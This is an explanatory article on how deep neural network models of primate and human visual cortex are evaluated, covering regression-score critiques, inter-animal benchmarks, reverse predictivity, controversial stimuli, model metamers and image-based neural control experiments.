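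The networks' predictions may have been accurate, but that couldn't show that path integration produces grid cells, because networks trained on the same task with other outputs almost never developed grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks scored high largely because of their effective dimensionality, since scores rose roughly with its logarithm. Dimensionality isn't always the main reason trained networks predict well, as Canatar and colleagues' results for IT show, so this explanation needs to be tested separately in each brain area.

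The position paper calls the wider problem an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. It argues that selecting networks for their regression scores has mostly led researchers to rediscover general properties of linear regression. A companion version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, concludes more mildly that the method is overused and the field needs a wider range of approaches.

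Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defend the grid cell models in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They report that networks that learn path integration develop hexagonal grid cells if their units' activity can't be negative. They give a mathematical theory of when this happens, and find that trained networks fit neural responses significantly better than models designed by hand. Schaeffer and colleagues say that Sorscher's group responded to the criticism in 2022 by arguing that this theory already covered the negative results and that the grids were robust to changes in the output.

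The two sides tested robustness over different ranges. The output consists of simulated cells that each respond around one place. The defenders varied the width of that response from 11 to 13 centimetres, while the critics varied it from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that the grids often disappeared. Both results can be right, but an explanation that works only within a narrow range must also account for why the brain would be in that range. The defenders also released code that produced square grids from a simpler output. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these grids vanished unless many units were randomly switched off during training, while path integration was just as good without this step.

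These criticisms don't refute the finding that trained networks fit the recordings better than hand-designed models, and the networks may well be better predictive tools. The critics dispute the explanation of where grid cells come from, and a regression score is poor evidence for that explanation. A single failure also doesn't show how often high scores are misleading, although Han and colleagues mention another possible case. In a 2021 comparison by Chang and colleagues, the best predictor of IT responses to faces was a mathematical model of face images whose operations have no obvious counterpart in neurons.

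Han and colleagues suggest treating prediction as a first step and then testing the proposed mechanism separately, for example by comparing a network's connections with the brain's anatomy. The grid cell networks failed a simple test of this kind because their grids had only one spacing, whereas animals' grids have several. Researchers could see this by looking at the units directly.

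## Comparing models with brains as brains are compared with each other

Grid cells made an unusually easy test because few brain areas have such a distinctive activity pattern. For other areas, researchers can compare the same area in two animals and use the result as a standard. If a network represents pictures as IT does, it should resemble a monkey's IT about as closely as another monkey's IT does.

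### The NeuroAI Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its behaviour could pass for a person's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, a position paper by Feather, Khosla and colleagues, extends this idea to the machine's internal representations. A model passes if its behaviour and representations both differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differ from another's.

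To run the test, a researcher picks a measure of similarity, such as regression or RSA, applies it to every pair of animals and to the model paired with each animal, and corrects both sets of scores for noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model isn't systematically further from the animals than they are from one another. Each measure gives a separate test, so a model can pass with regression and fail with RSA.

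Some models already come close to this standard. Feather and colleagues report that the best ones reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between individuals in macaque IT, human visual fMRI and mouse visual cortex. This is compatible with the finding that networks explain only about half of the variance in IT. If one monkey's IT explained 55 per cent of the variance in another's, a network that explained 50 per cent would reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between individuals. Models remain far below the standard in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, and also fall short of it in human hearing and language.

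The behavioural half of the test is harder to pass. Feather and colleagues accept that vision models don't yet behave enough like people. A model that is much better than people at a task also fails, because anyone could tell it apart from a person. They allow researchers to test a model of a single brain area without requiring it to reproduce the whole animal's behaviour.

They also use comparisons between animals to answer Malhotra and Bowers, who found that changing the backgrounds more than halved networks' scores for predicting IT. If a second monkey saw the objects on different backgrounds, its IT might also become much worse at predicting the first monkey's. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how large a fall would be suspicious.

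The test is statistically weak because a model passes when researchers fail to find a difference, and differences are hard to detect in small datasets. With two macaques, there are only two scores between animals (each predicting the other) and two between the network and the animals. Even if both of the network's scores are worse than both of the animals', a standard two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.33, so no network could fail this part at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers can still compare the averages, but they can't tell whether a gap between them is due to chance.

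Feather and colleagues acknowledge that poor data can make the test too lenient, but they blame the datasets rather than the test. They recommend checking how the similarity between animals changes as researchers add neurons, stimuli or repeats. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolation suggested that the similarity would approach a perfect score with enough neurons, so a low score between two mice mostly reflects how little of each brain the researchers recorded. If the similarity levelled off below a perfect score, the remaining gap would be a real difference between individuals.

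### One other brain or the average of nine

Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to their 47 networks and the fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. They calculated two reference scores for each of 19 visual regions. For the lower one, they used one person's activity in a region to predict another's, and averaged the scores over 50 pairs of people. For the higher one, they used the average activity of nine people to predict the tenth person's.

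Under linear predictivity, the best network matched or exceeded the lower reference in 13 of the 19 regions and reached 79 to 97 per cent of it in the other six. The paper describes this as saturation in almost all regions. The highest ratio to the reference was 1.33, for a ResNet-50 trained to match pictures with captions. Under RSA, no network reached the reference, and the highest ratio was 0.86.

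A network can predict a person's brain better than another human brain does and still explain little of the variance. In V3A, a region in the upper part of the visual cortex, the best network explained only 16% of the variance (an R² of 0.16). That was 1.26 times the human reference, which must therefore have explained about 13%.

Noise accounts for at least some of the network's advantage. In the earlier example, two people's voxels carried the same signal and noise made up half of the variance in each recording. With ten such people, the possible predictors of one person's responses would do as follows:

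| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One other person | 25% |
| The average of nine other people | 45% |
| A perfect, noise-free model | 50% |

A network that explained 30 per cent would reach 120 per cent of the lower reference, 67 per cent of the higher one and 60 per cent of the possible maximum. The correction Feather and colleagues prescribe is meant to remove this effect, but it depends on a good estimate of the noise.

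Höfling and colleagues suggest that the averaged brain may be the more meaningful target. That target is harder to match, but no one has an averaged brain, and an individual brain would usually fail to match it too. Feather and colleagues make the related point that a model that scores higher than individuals may have come to resemble an average brain, much as the average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the guesses. It would then be a good model of what people have in common, but it would resemble each person's brain less closely than its score suggests.

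Neither reference helps much in choosing among the best networks. Höfling and colleagues counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95 per cent confidence interval, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the ten people. In most regions, several networks tied for best. They included video and image networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and one network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

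This rule probably produces too many ties. Suppose network A scores 0.02 higher than network B in each of the ten people, and A's scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.05. The interval around A's average would extend about 0.03 either way, so B would count as tied even though it did worse in all ten. Comparing the two networks within each person would reveal the difference. But a consistent difference of 0.02 might not matter much when both networks leave most of the variance unexplained.

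### Mappings that work between animals

Comparing brains with each other can also help determine how flexible the mapping from a network to a brain should be. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They call this the inter-animal transform class. If matching neurons one to one between monkeys predicted responses as accurately as looser mappings, such as weighted sums, researchers would have no reason to allow a network the looser mappings.

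The right mapping should find the same area similar across animals and different areas dissimilar. To measure this, Thobani and colleagues used:

specificity = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. Some invented numbers show why a mapping can be too strict as well as too loose:

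| Mapping | Same area (a) | Other areas (b) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| About right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Too loose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The strict mapping makes everything look different, including V1 in two animals. The loose one makes everything look alike.

Thobani and colleagues first tried several mappings on simulated animals, which were copies of one network with different starting weights and a different order of training images. Ridge regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because of the nonlinear step. The activations of two copies were close to weighted sums of each other before this step, less so after it, and close again once the next layer had computed its weighted sums. Yamins and Nayebi's theory also relies on the way the nonlinear step disrupts mixtures of units.

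The team therefore built a mapping that undoes the nonlinear step, takes weighted sums and applies the step again. It predicted the copies almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million responses and was better at telling the layers apart.

Results from real brains were similar but weaker. In recordings from 31 mice that saw 118 stimuli, an approximate version of the new mapping predicted one mouse's responses from those of other mice better than ridge regression. In human fMRI, it had no advantage over ridge, perhaps because each voxel pools too many neurons for the nonlinear step's effect to be visible. The strictest method tested, a form of one-to-one matching that allows for populations of different sizes, predicted worst in both species and was worse than ridge at distinguishing brain areas.

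These results partly answer the complaint that regression is too flexible. People's brains differ enough that stricter methods fail to match V1 in one person with V1 in another. However, Thobani and colleagues compared only a few mappings, and 1,000 photographs were too few to try a very flexible one on the human data. Telling V1 from V4 may also be easier than telling two rival models of V4 apart. When Han and colleagues used ridge regression to identify a known network, the wrong architecture sometimes scored higher than the right one, even without noise.

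When two monkeys are compared, either one's brain can be used to predict the other's, which suggests that models and brains should also be compared in both directions. Thobani and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a constraint on how their units are arranged in space, which gives them a layout more like that of the visual cortex. Networks with and without the constraint scored almost the same when they were used to predict human fMRI. When the fMRI was used to predict the networks, their scores differed clearly and were highest with a moderate constraint.

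### Predicting the network from the brain

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) turned this second direction into a separate measure, which uses regression to predict each of the network's units from the neurons. The usual score measures forward predictivity. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, cars and chairs, on indoor, outdoor and natural backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects in other styles, such as outlines or drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks with high forward scores explained about half of the variance in macaque IT, but IT activity did not predict many of the networks' units. When one monkey's IT was used to predict another's, accuracy was about the same in both directions.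 The researchers conclude that networks contain features that the monkeys' IT lacks.

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts badly "unique". Their conference report, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), found that the common units were also more closely related to behaviour. The recordings came from 288 IT sites in two macaques that had to choose which of two objects they had seen. There were 45 tasks, one for each pair of ten objects, and 80 people provided human data. In four networks of different designs, the tenth of units that IT predicted best were better than the tenth it predicted worst at predicting which images people and monkeys found hard. Likewise, IT neurons that the other monkey's IT predicted well were better at predicting human behaviour.

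This is good evidence that the split between common and unique units isn't arbitrary, though the split may partly depend on the choice of images. A unit that responds strongly to the difference between a bear and a chair will be easy to predict from IT and useful for telling bears from chairs. A unit that distinguishes silk from wool might be just as human-like, but it would have little to do with the images or the tasks, so it could easily be classified as unique.

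Muzellec and Kar found that reverse predictivity depends on the dimensionality of a network's features, on its training objective and on whether it resists adversarial changes to an image. At a seminar in February 2026, Muzellec said that greater capacity and training for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity (Dodaro, 2026, *Neuroscience Seminars at York University*). Training on several tasks that matter for behaviour helped to avoid this. A network can therefore rank higher on a leaderboard based on forward predictivity while acquiring more features that the brain doesn't share.

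Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the role of dimensionality by changing it during training. They lowered a network's effective dimensionality by adding a penalty that made its variance fall off more steeply from its strongest directions to its weakest. They then compared the network with older recordings of responses to 3,200 images at 168 IT sites. Reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 per cent of the variance, although the training used no brain data.

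Forward predictivity fell. To combine the two, Kostousov and colleagues used an index that Muzellec and Kar had introduced, where F is the forward score and R the reverse score:

combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

The index rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. These rounded figures imply that forward predictivity started in the mid-40s or higher and ended near 33 per cent, a larger loss than the "modest" one the paper describes.

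A network can also gain on reverse predictivity by representing less. Suppose a brain area has four independent features of equal strength, and three networks contain different numbers of them:

| The network's features | Forward | Reverse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the area's four | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| All four, plus twelve others | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Exactly the area's four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

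The two networks have the same combined score, although the first lacks features found in the brain area and the second has many extra ones. Publishing the score for each direction separately avoids this confusion. Thobani and colleagues' result can also be read another way. A constraint that makes neighbouring units respond alike leaves fewer independent features, so the brain might predict such a network better partly because there is less to predict.

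### The neurons that nobody recorded

A unit may also look unique because the electrodes missed the neurons that would have predicted it. Researchers can use every unit in a network's layer but only a few hundred sites in IT, which has millions of neurons.

A network that exactly copies a brain area can still get a low reverse score if few neurons are recorded. Suppose the area has 1,000 independent features of equal strength, and a researcher records 100 neurons that each carry a different feature. The network predicts all 100 neurons perfectly, so its forward score is 100 per cent. But those neurons can predict only 100 of the network's 1,000 units, so the reverse score is 10 per cent.

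The symmetry between monkeys doesn't rule this out. If the researcher records 100 neurons from a second monkey with the same 1,000 features, about ten of them will match neurons recorded from the first. Each monkey's recorded neurons then predict about 10 per cent of the other's, and the comparison is symmetrical because the researcher has sampled both brains equally sparsely.

A fairer comparison would also sample the network sparsely. With 100 randomly chosen units, the perfect copy would score about 10 per cent in both directions, like the second monkey. A network that had the same 1,000 features plus 1,000 of its own would score about 5 per cent in both directions. Extra features would then lower the score below the second monkey's, rather than create a difference between the two directions.

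Real neurons have overlapping responses, so a few hundred of them reveal much more than they would in this example. Sampling also can't fully explain differences between networks that researchers compare with the same neurons. Kostousov and colleagues more than doubled the reverse score without adding any recording sites. But sparse sampling lowers the reverse score most for networks with many independent features, and those are the networks their penalty removed. It is therefore hard to say how much of the original asymmetry came from features that IT lacks and how much from features that the electrodes missed. Thobani and colleagues list this problem among those they have yet to address. Researchers could investigate it by adding neurons gradually and checking whether the units that seemed unique become predictable.

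### A region's relations to other regions

Höfling and colleagues found a way to distinguish networks with tied scores without predicting individual units. Their method relies on each visual region resembling some regions more than others. V1 in one person should predict V1 in another person best, V2 fairly well, and a region that responds to faces rather badly. These scores form the region's alignment pattern. A network that represents pictures as V1 does should produce a similar pattern.

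In this invented example, two networks predict V1 equally well:

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face region | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Network A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.997 |
| Network B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

Networks A and B would tie on an ordinary V1 benchmark, but B predicts the face region as well as it predicts V1, so it must contain a good deal that V1 lacks. The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a network with a tenth of A's scores in every region would match the human pattern as closely as A does. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to tie with the best on both score and pattern.

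They used the 19 regions and concentrated on RSA because linear predictivity was close to its limit. The human patterns were consistent, with one person's pattern correlating with the average of the others' at 0.68 to 0.91, depending on the region. Every network fell short of this. Networks with tied scores often had very different patterns, and requiring a good pattern as well as a good score greatly reduced the number of candidates for most regions.

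The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos, lost the most under this comparison. They had the highest overall scores under both RSA and linear predictivity, but their patterns matched those of most regions poorly, so the second requirement ruled them out for most of the 19. Under linear predictivity, they predicted V1 and much later regions about equally well. Höfling and colleagues argue that a good model of V1 shouldn't do this, since later regions respond to more complex features. V-JEPA 2 may still be the best tool for forecasting responses across the whole visual cortex, which benefits from having features for every region at once.

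The human patterns might depend partly on how fMRI works. Neighbouring regions can blur together in a scan, which would make V1 in one person a better predictor of V2 in another than its neurons alone would. Networks have no such blur. Höfling and colleagues checked the patterns against independent data, a map of the physical connections between regions averaged over 1,065 people. The agreement was strong for V1, with a correlation of 0.82, and better than chance in six regions, but close to zero in V4. The V4 pattern could still be right, because two regions can respond alike without being directly connected. The case for the patterns is strongest in the early visual areas, where anatomy also supports them.

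## Testing models with specially made stimuli

Alignment patterns can separate networks with tied scores, but they come from ordinary videos, in which many features occur together. In a photograph, a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur, so a network that detects only fur can predict a neuron that responds only to the outline. If the two features correlate at 0.95 across a set of photographs, fur will explain 90 per cent of the neuron's variance. More photographs won't reveal the mistake, because fur and outline occur together in those too. An image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin would reveal it, because the neuron would respond but the encoding model would predict no response.

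### Prediction and controlled experiments

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) builds a wider criticism of the field on this problem. It distinguishes prediction-based experiments, which score a model on many varied stimuli, from controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property and measures the effect. For example, people call a picture of a cat with elephant skin a cat, whereas networks often classify by texture. Only a test that separates shape from texture can reveal this difference.

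Brain-Score turned a controlled experiment into a prediction-based one. One of its behavioural datasets came from a study that altered pictures in 17 ways, such as replacing photographs with line drawings to test the role of shape. The platform averaged the results for all 17 into its overall behavioural score. A network that matches people on 70 per cent of photographs and 10 per cent of line drawings would get the same average as one that matches them on 40 per cent of both.

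Bowers and colleagues stress that good predictions are only correlations, since a digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly even though the two work in entirely different ways. They describe simulations by Dujmović and colleagues (2022), who trained a network on photographs in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the object's category. The network learned to classify by the patch. The team varied the patch positions and used RSA to compare the network with macaque IT. When categories that IT represents as similar had patches close together, the network scored about as high as one trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches.

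The team had to arrange the patches to suit the IT data, so we can't learn from the simulations how often this happens by accident. But they show that a network can get a competitive RSA score with features that monkeys don't use.

The critics' other main claim was that networks explained almost none of the findings of a century of research on human vision. Even the ten networks at the top of Brain-Score made errors on edge-only images that overlapped little with people's errors. Agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This criticism is now more dated than the argument about correlation. Bowers and colleagues themselves noted that networks trained on far more images made more human-like errors, and Gokce and Schrimpf later found the same trend in their own networks.

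Members of the Brain-Score community replied that the critics disputed the leading models without producing better ones. They considered building a separate model for each phenomenon fragmented and unconstructive, and outlined plans to add more comparisons with people to the platform. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) described networks as a way of expressing many different hypotheses. On that view, the failure of particular networks doesn't count against the whole approach.

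In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues denied ever proposing to abandon neural networks. They rejected the requirement that a model of vision be able to process photographs. JIM, a 1990s network that recognises only simple line drawings, accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together, which current networks fail to represent. Models like JIM would score badly on Brain-Score or couldn't be tested on it. Bowers and colleagues also acknowledged some successes, such as networks trained without labels that reproduce human illusions of gloss.

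The two sides' positions on testing are compatible, since a benchmark can include controlled experiments as long as it scores the difference between conditions instead of the average. But a benchmark based on a psychological finding can still mislead. One example involves Gestalt processing, the grouping of separate elements into a whole, as when people see a row of dots as a line. The title of an August 2026 conference paper by Dujmović and colleagues, listed by MIT Quest, states that networks with good scores on one of Brain-Score's tests of Gestalt processing don't do it the way people do.

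Networks may still acquire some grouping abilities with more training. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision*, Lonnqvist (2025) studied how networks join separate fragments into one outline. Networks with a stronger bias towards contour integration did better at the study's recognition task, and this bias increased with the size of the training set. Training networks to integrate contours also made them rely more on shape. A high score on a grouping task could therefore reflect a human-like process in some networks and a shortcut in others.

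### Controversial stimuli

Controlled experiments test an idea the researcher already has, such as that networks rely on texture. Researchers who don't know how two models differ can have a computer search for images on which the models disagree, called controversial stimuli. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so these digits can't show which model classifies more like people do. Researchers instead make a shape that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see.

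The computer changes an image step by step to maximise the first model's probability for "3" multiplied by the second model's probability for "7". If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81. For an ordinary 3, they might be 0.99 and 0.01, so the product is only about 0.01. Researchers can also pick controversial stimuli from existing images, according to a review that the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* summarises.

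Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tested models this way in 2020 with digits and small photographs, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. When a standard network and an adversarially trained one gave different answers, people usually agreed with the adversarially trained one. The models that best predicted people's judgements were those that learn what the images in each category look like, rather than only how to tell the categories apart.

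The method also works on similarity judgements. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks. They note that models based on different theories of face perception often make indistinguishable predictions for randomly chosen faces. They therefore asked 864 people to judge how different two faces looked, using both random pairs and pairs chosen because the networks' predictions differed.

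A controversial image can show which of two models is closer to people, but both models may be wrong in ways that the image doesn't reveal. For example, if both networks ignore the order of an object's parts, searching for images on which they disagree won't reveal that fault.

### Model metamers

Another kind of specially made image can expose a fault in one network without a second network for comparison. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour to a person, because the eye has only three types of colour receptor. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that differs from a natural image but produces the same activations in one layer of a network. Researchers can make one by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the layer's activations match those for the natural image.

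Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds the brightness of two pixels. An image with brightnesses of 3 and 1 gives the same activation, 4, as an image with 1 and 3. Every later layer then receives the same input for both, so the network must give them the same label. If people see a dog in one image and nothing recognisable in the other, the network has discarded information that human vision keeps.

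Metamers also limit how well encoding models can predict brain responses. When two images produce the same activations in a layer, a regression on that layer has to predict the same response to both, whatever its weights, so it cannot fit a neuron that responds to only one of them. Tests with photographs seldom reveal this, because they rarely include two different objects that produce the same activations.

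Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott studied metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Reznik and colleagues report one of its main findings, that how well people recognised a network's metamers correlated closely with how well other networks recognised them. The metamers that people couldn't recognise were therefore mostly unrecognisable to other networks too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks don't. So networks can agree about which photographs are alike, as Huh and colleagues found, and still differ greatly in what they ignore.

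### Images made to control neurons

An encoding model can predict a neuron's response to new images. Researchers can therefore start with any picture, calculate which small change to the pixels would raise the predicted response most, make that change, and repeat. If the model's predictions are accurate, the real neuron should respond strongly to the final image.

Pouya Bashivan and colleagues at MIT had an early success with this approach in 2019. According to MIT News, they used their best model of the visual system to design images to control single neurons and whole populations of neurons midway along the visual pathway, then tested the images in animals. Some of the images produced very high activity in individual neurons. An encoding model that relied only on accidental correlations in photographs probably would not have achieved this.

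The approach also works in people. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used encoding models of human brain responses to generate images that reliably drove activity in the targeted regions. This held in both early and late visual areas and across participants.

However, one model's success doesn't show whether its rivals would have done as well. Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard tested this in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), using two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially trained. They recorded from the face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted an encoding model from each network to the responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost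 equally well.

The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. For each site and network, they made 11 versions of every photograph, ranging from ones that should suppress the neurons' firing to ones that should increase it. The monkey saw these images the next day. If a network had the right features, firing should have risen steadily from the first version to the last. These were the average correlations between the intended and the recorded responses:

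| | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

This may be because the images from the adversarially trained network emphasised the contours of whole faces, while those from the standard network changed local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, images that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

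The gap is large and appeared in both monkeys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the averages come from five sites per monkey, all chosen for reliability and all in areas that respond to faces, where outlines may matter more than elsewhere. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the response, so firing may have risen much less than the encoding model predicted.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a larger experiment that covered more areas and networks. The group recorded from five macaques, with electrodes in V4, the front of IT, or V3, which lies between V2 and V4. They fitted encoding models from ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, to responses to about 1,000 photographs. All except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but the images they generated looked very different. The images that consistently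 changed firing as intended came from the adversarially trained ResNet and transformer, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. This result is unlikely to be specific to ResNet-50, because it held for two architectures.

The group published a fuller account in October 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*. It describes the 11 target firing rates as extending far beyond the range that natural images produce. The encoding model therefore has to identify the right features and accurately predict responses stronger than any in the data used to fit it.

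### Why a good predictor can fail at control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the results with a simplified linear model. Some features, such as very fine patterns, vary much less than others across natural images, so a regression can give them badly wrong weights without losing much accuracy. But when a researcher uses those weights to alter an image, the wrong weights determine much of the alteration.

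Suppose photographs vary in two independent features: the outline of a face, with a variance of 1, and a fine texture, with a variance of 0.01. A neuron responds only to the outline, so its true weights are 1 and 0. If the regression gives weights of 1 and 2, its prediction is wrong by twice the value of the texture feature. This error has a variance of 2² × 0.01, or 0.04. The neuron's responses have a variance of 1, so R² is 0.96.

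To increase the predicted response, the researcher changes the features in proportion to the fitted weights, raising the outline by 1 and the texture by 2. The calculation for the whole change is:

predicted increase = 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5

actual increase = 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1

The neuron's response rises by only a fifth of the predicted amount, although the encoding model predicts responses to photographs almost perfectly. The new image is also very unnatural, because its outline has changed by one standard deviation but its texture has changed by 20 standard deviations. The standard deviation of texture across photographs is only 0.1.

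The theory also explains why some encoding models that couldn't drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other models would work. In the example, a better model would raise the outline by 1 and leave the texture unchanged. The faulty model would correctly predict an increase of 1 for that image, because its wrong weight has no effect when the texture doesn't change.

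Noisy data can easily produce errors of this size. In ordinary least squares, the variance of a weight's error is the noise variance divided by the product of the number of images and the feature's variance. With 100 photographs and a noise variance of 4, the typical error is 0.2 for the outline's weight and 2 for the texture's. Wang and colleagues use more advanced mathematics to predict when control will fail, based on the number of images, the number of features and the noise. Like Canatar and colleagues' theory of prediction, theirs depends on how the variance is spread across directions.

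The problem may lie in the mapping rather than the network. In the example, a ridge penalty of 10 would reduce the texture's weight from 2 to about 0.18 and the outline's from 1 to about 0.91, and the neuron would then respond about as predicted. But the experiments with ten networks already used ridge regression, and it gave good control with some networks and poor control with others, so the networks' features must matter too. Prince and colleagues planned to vary the mapping as well, for example by using sparse weights, which would help separate the two causes.

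### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny misleading changes to an image, so it should discourage the network from relying on fine patterns that vary little in photographs. These are the patterns that cause trouble in Wang and colleagues' theory. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network's tuning closer to the brain's without training it on brain data.

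McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, looked for the same weakness in encoding models of human fMRI. They used 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to predict areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. They then searched for changes too small for people to notice that would alter the predicted response as much as possible:

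sensitivity = largest |prediction for the original − prediction for the altered image|

The networks had nearly equal scores on ordinary prediction tests, but their predictions differed much more in sensitivity to small image changes. For one widely used network, an almost invisible change to a picture could push the predicted response of the face area to an extreme value, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little effect. Predictions from the adversarially trained networks were much more stable. A change that disrupted one standard network's predictions tended not to affect another's, which suggests they relied on different features to reach similar scores.

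This is weaker evidence of similarity to the brain than the Harvard recordings, because nobody showed the altered images to people in a scanner. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that changes people can't see should barely affect these brain areas. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how such targeted noise affects voxels. Adversarially trained networks were also bound to do well to some extent, since their training rewards this kind of stability.

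Reznik and colleagues tested how far the benefit extends, using four of the most robust image classifiers available. They took two classifiers at a time and assigned each a different category, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A program then searched for a single image that both classifiers would place in their assigned categories. To keep the images recognisable, the program adjusted the inputs of a separate network that generates photo-like pictures, rather than altering pixels directly. This produced 1,008 images, and ten people chose between the two assigned categories for each one.

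The four classifiers agreed with people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the images made to target them. The design guarantees an average of about 50 per cent, because the two classifiers compared on each image always give different answers and each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The informative result is therefore that none of the four did much better than the rest. In simulations, a classifier that matched the average person scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent even on images made to target it.

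Seventeen other adversarially trained networks provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The images may still be unusually hard for these networks, because the search selected images that similar networks got wrong. Among the 17, the networks that best resisted misleading changes agreed with people no more often than the others did.

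These results are compatible with the Harvard ones. Adversarial training restricts a network's answers only for images very close to its training photographs, which in Reznik and colleagues' networks meant changing each pixel's colour values by at most 4 levels out of 255. It does not directly constrain the boundary between "lion" and "race car" in images far from any photograph. A network can therefore acquire IT-like tuning to the contours of faces and still place category boundaries differently from people.

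### Should unnatural images count?

One can object that a model of natural vision shouldn't have to predict responses to images that no animal would ever encounter. This is largely right for a predictive tool. If a researcher only wants to forecast responses to photographs, a wrong weight on a feature that hardly varies in photographs does little harm. The error matters if the researcher also uses the tool to design images.

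The objection is much weaker for a computational model of the brain. Neurons respond to strange images using the same circuits they use for ordinary ones, so a model that carries out the same computations should predict the responses to both. People also cope well with many unnatural stimuli, including line drawings. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, used videos that disrupted objects' appearance but preserved how they moved. Human perception and macaque IT remained robust, whereas most video-recognition networks generalised poorly. Networks trained to predict what happens next did better and matched IT most closely. None of the networks reproduced the shift in IT's response over time, from depending mainly on appearance to encoding motion regardless of appearance.

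A network with all the right features can still fail on synthetic images, because regression weights fitted to photographs may not suit them. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images* (2026) provides responses to 284 synthetic images from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Tests on these images revealed differences between models that did not appear in tests on photographs, and the models did worse on images that were further from the data used to fit them. Researchers could refit the weights on some of the synthetic images and test them on the rest. If the predictions recover, the network has the right features and the original weights were wrong. Otherwise, the network probably lacks something that the brain represents.

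It is also unfair to search for a network's worst mistakes and then compare it with people without searching for theirs in the same way. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each brain may have its own weaknesses, which are hard to find because researchers can't easily optimise images against one person. The best available solution is to use images made to target other networks and compare the result with agreement between people, as Reznik and colleagues did with the 17 additional networks.

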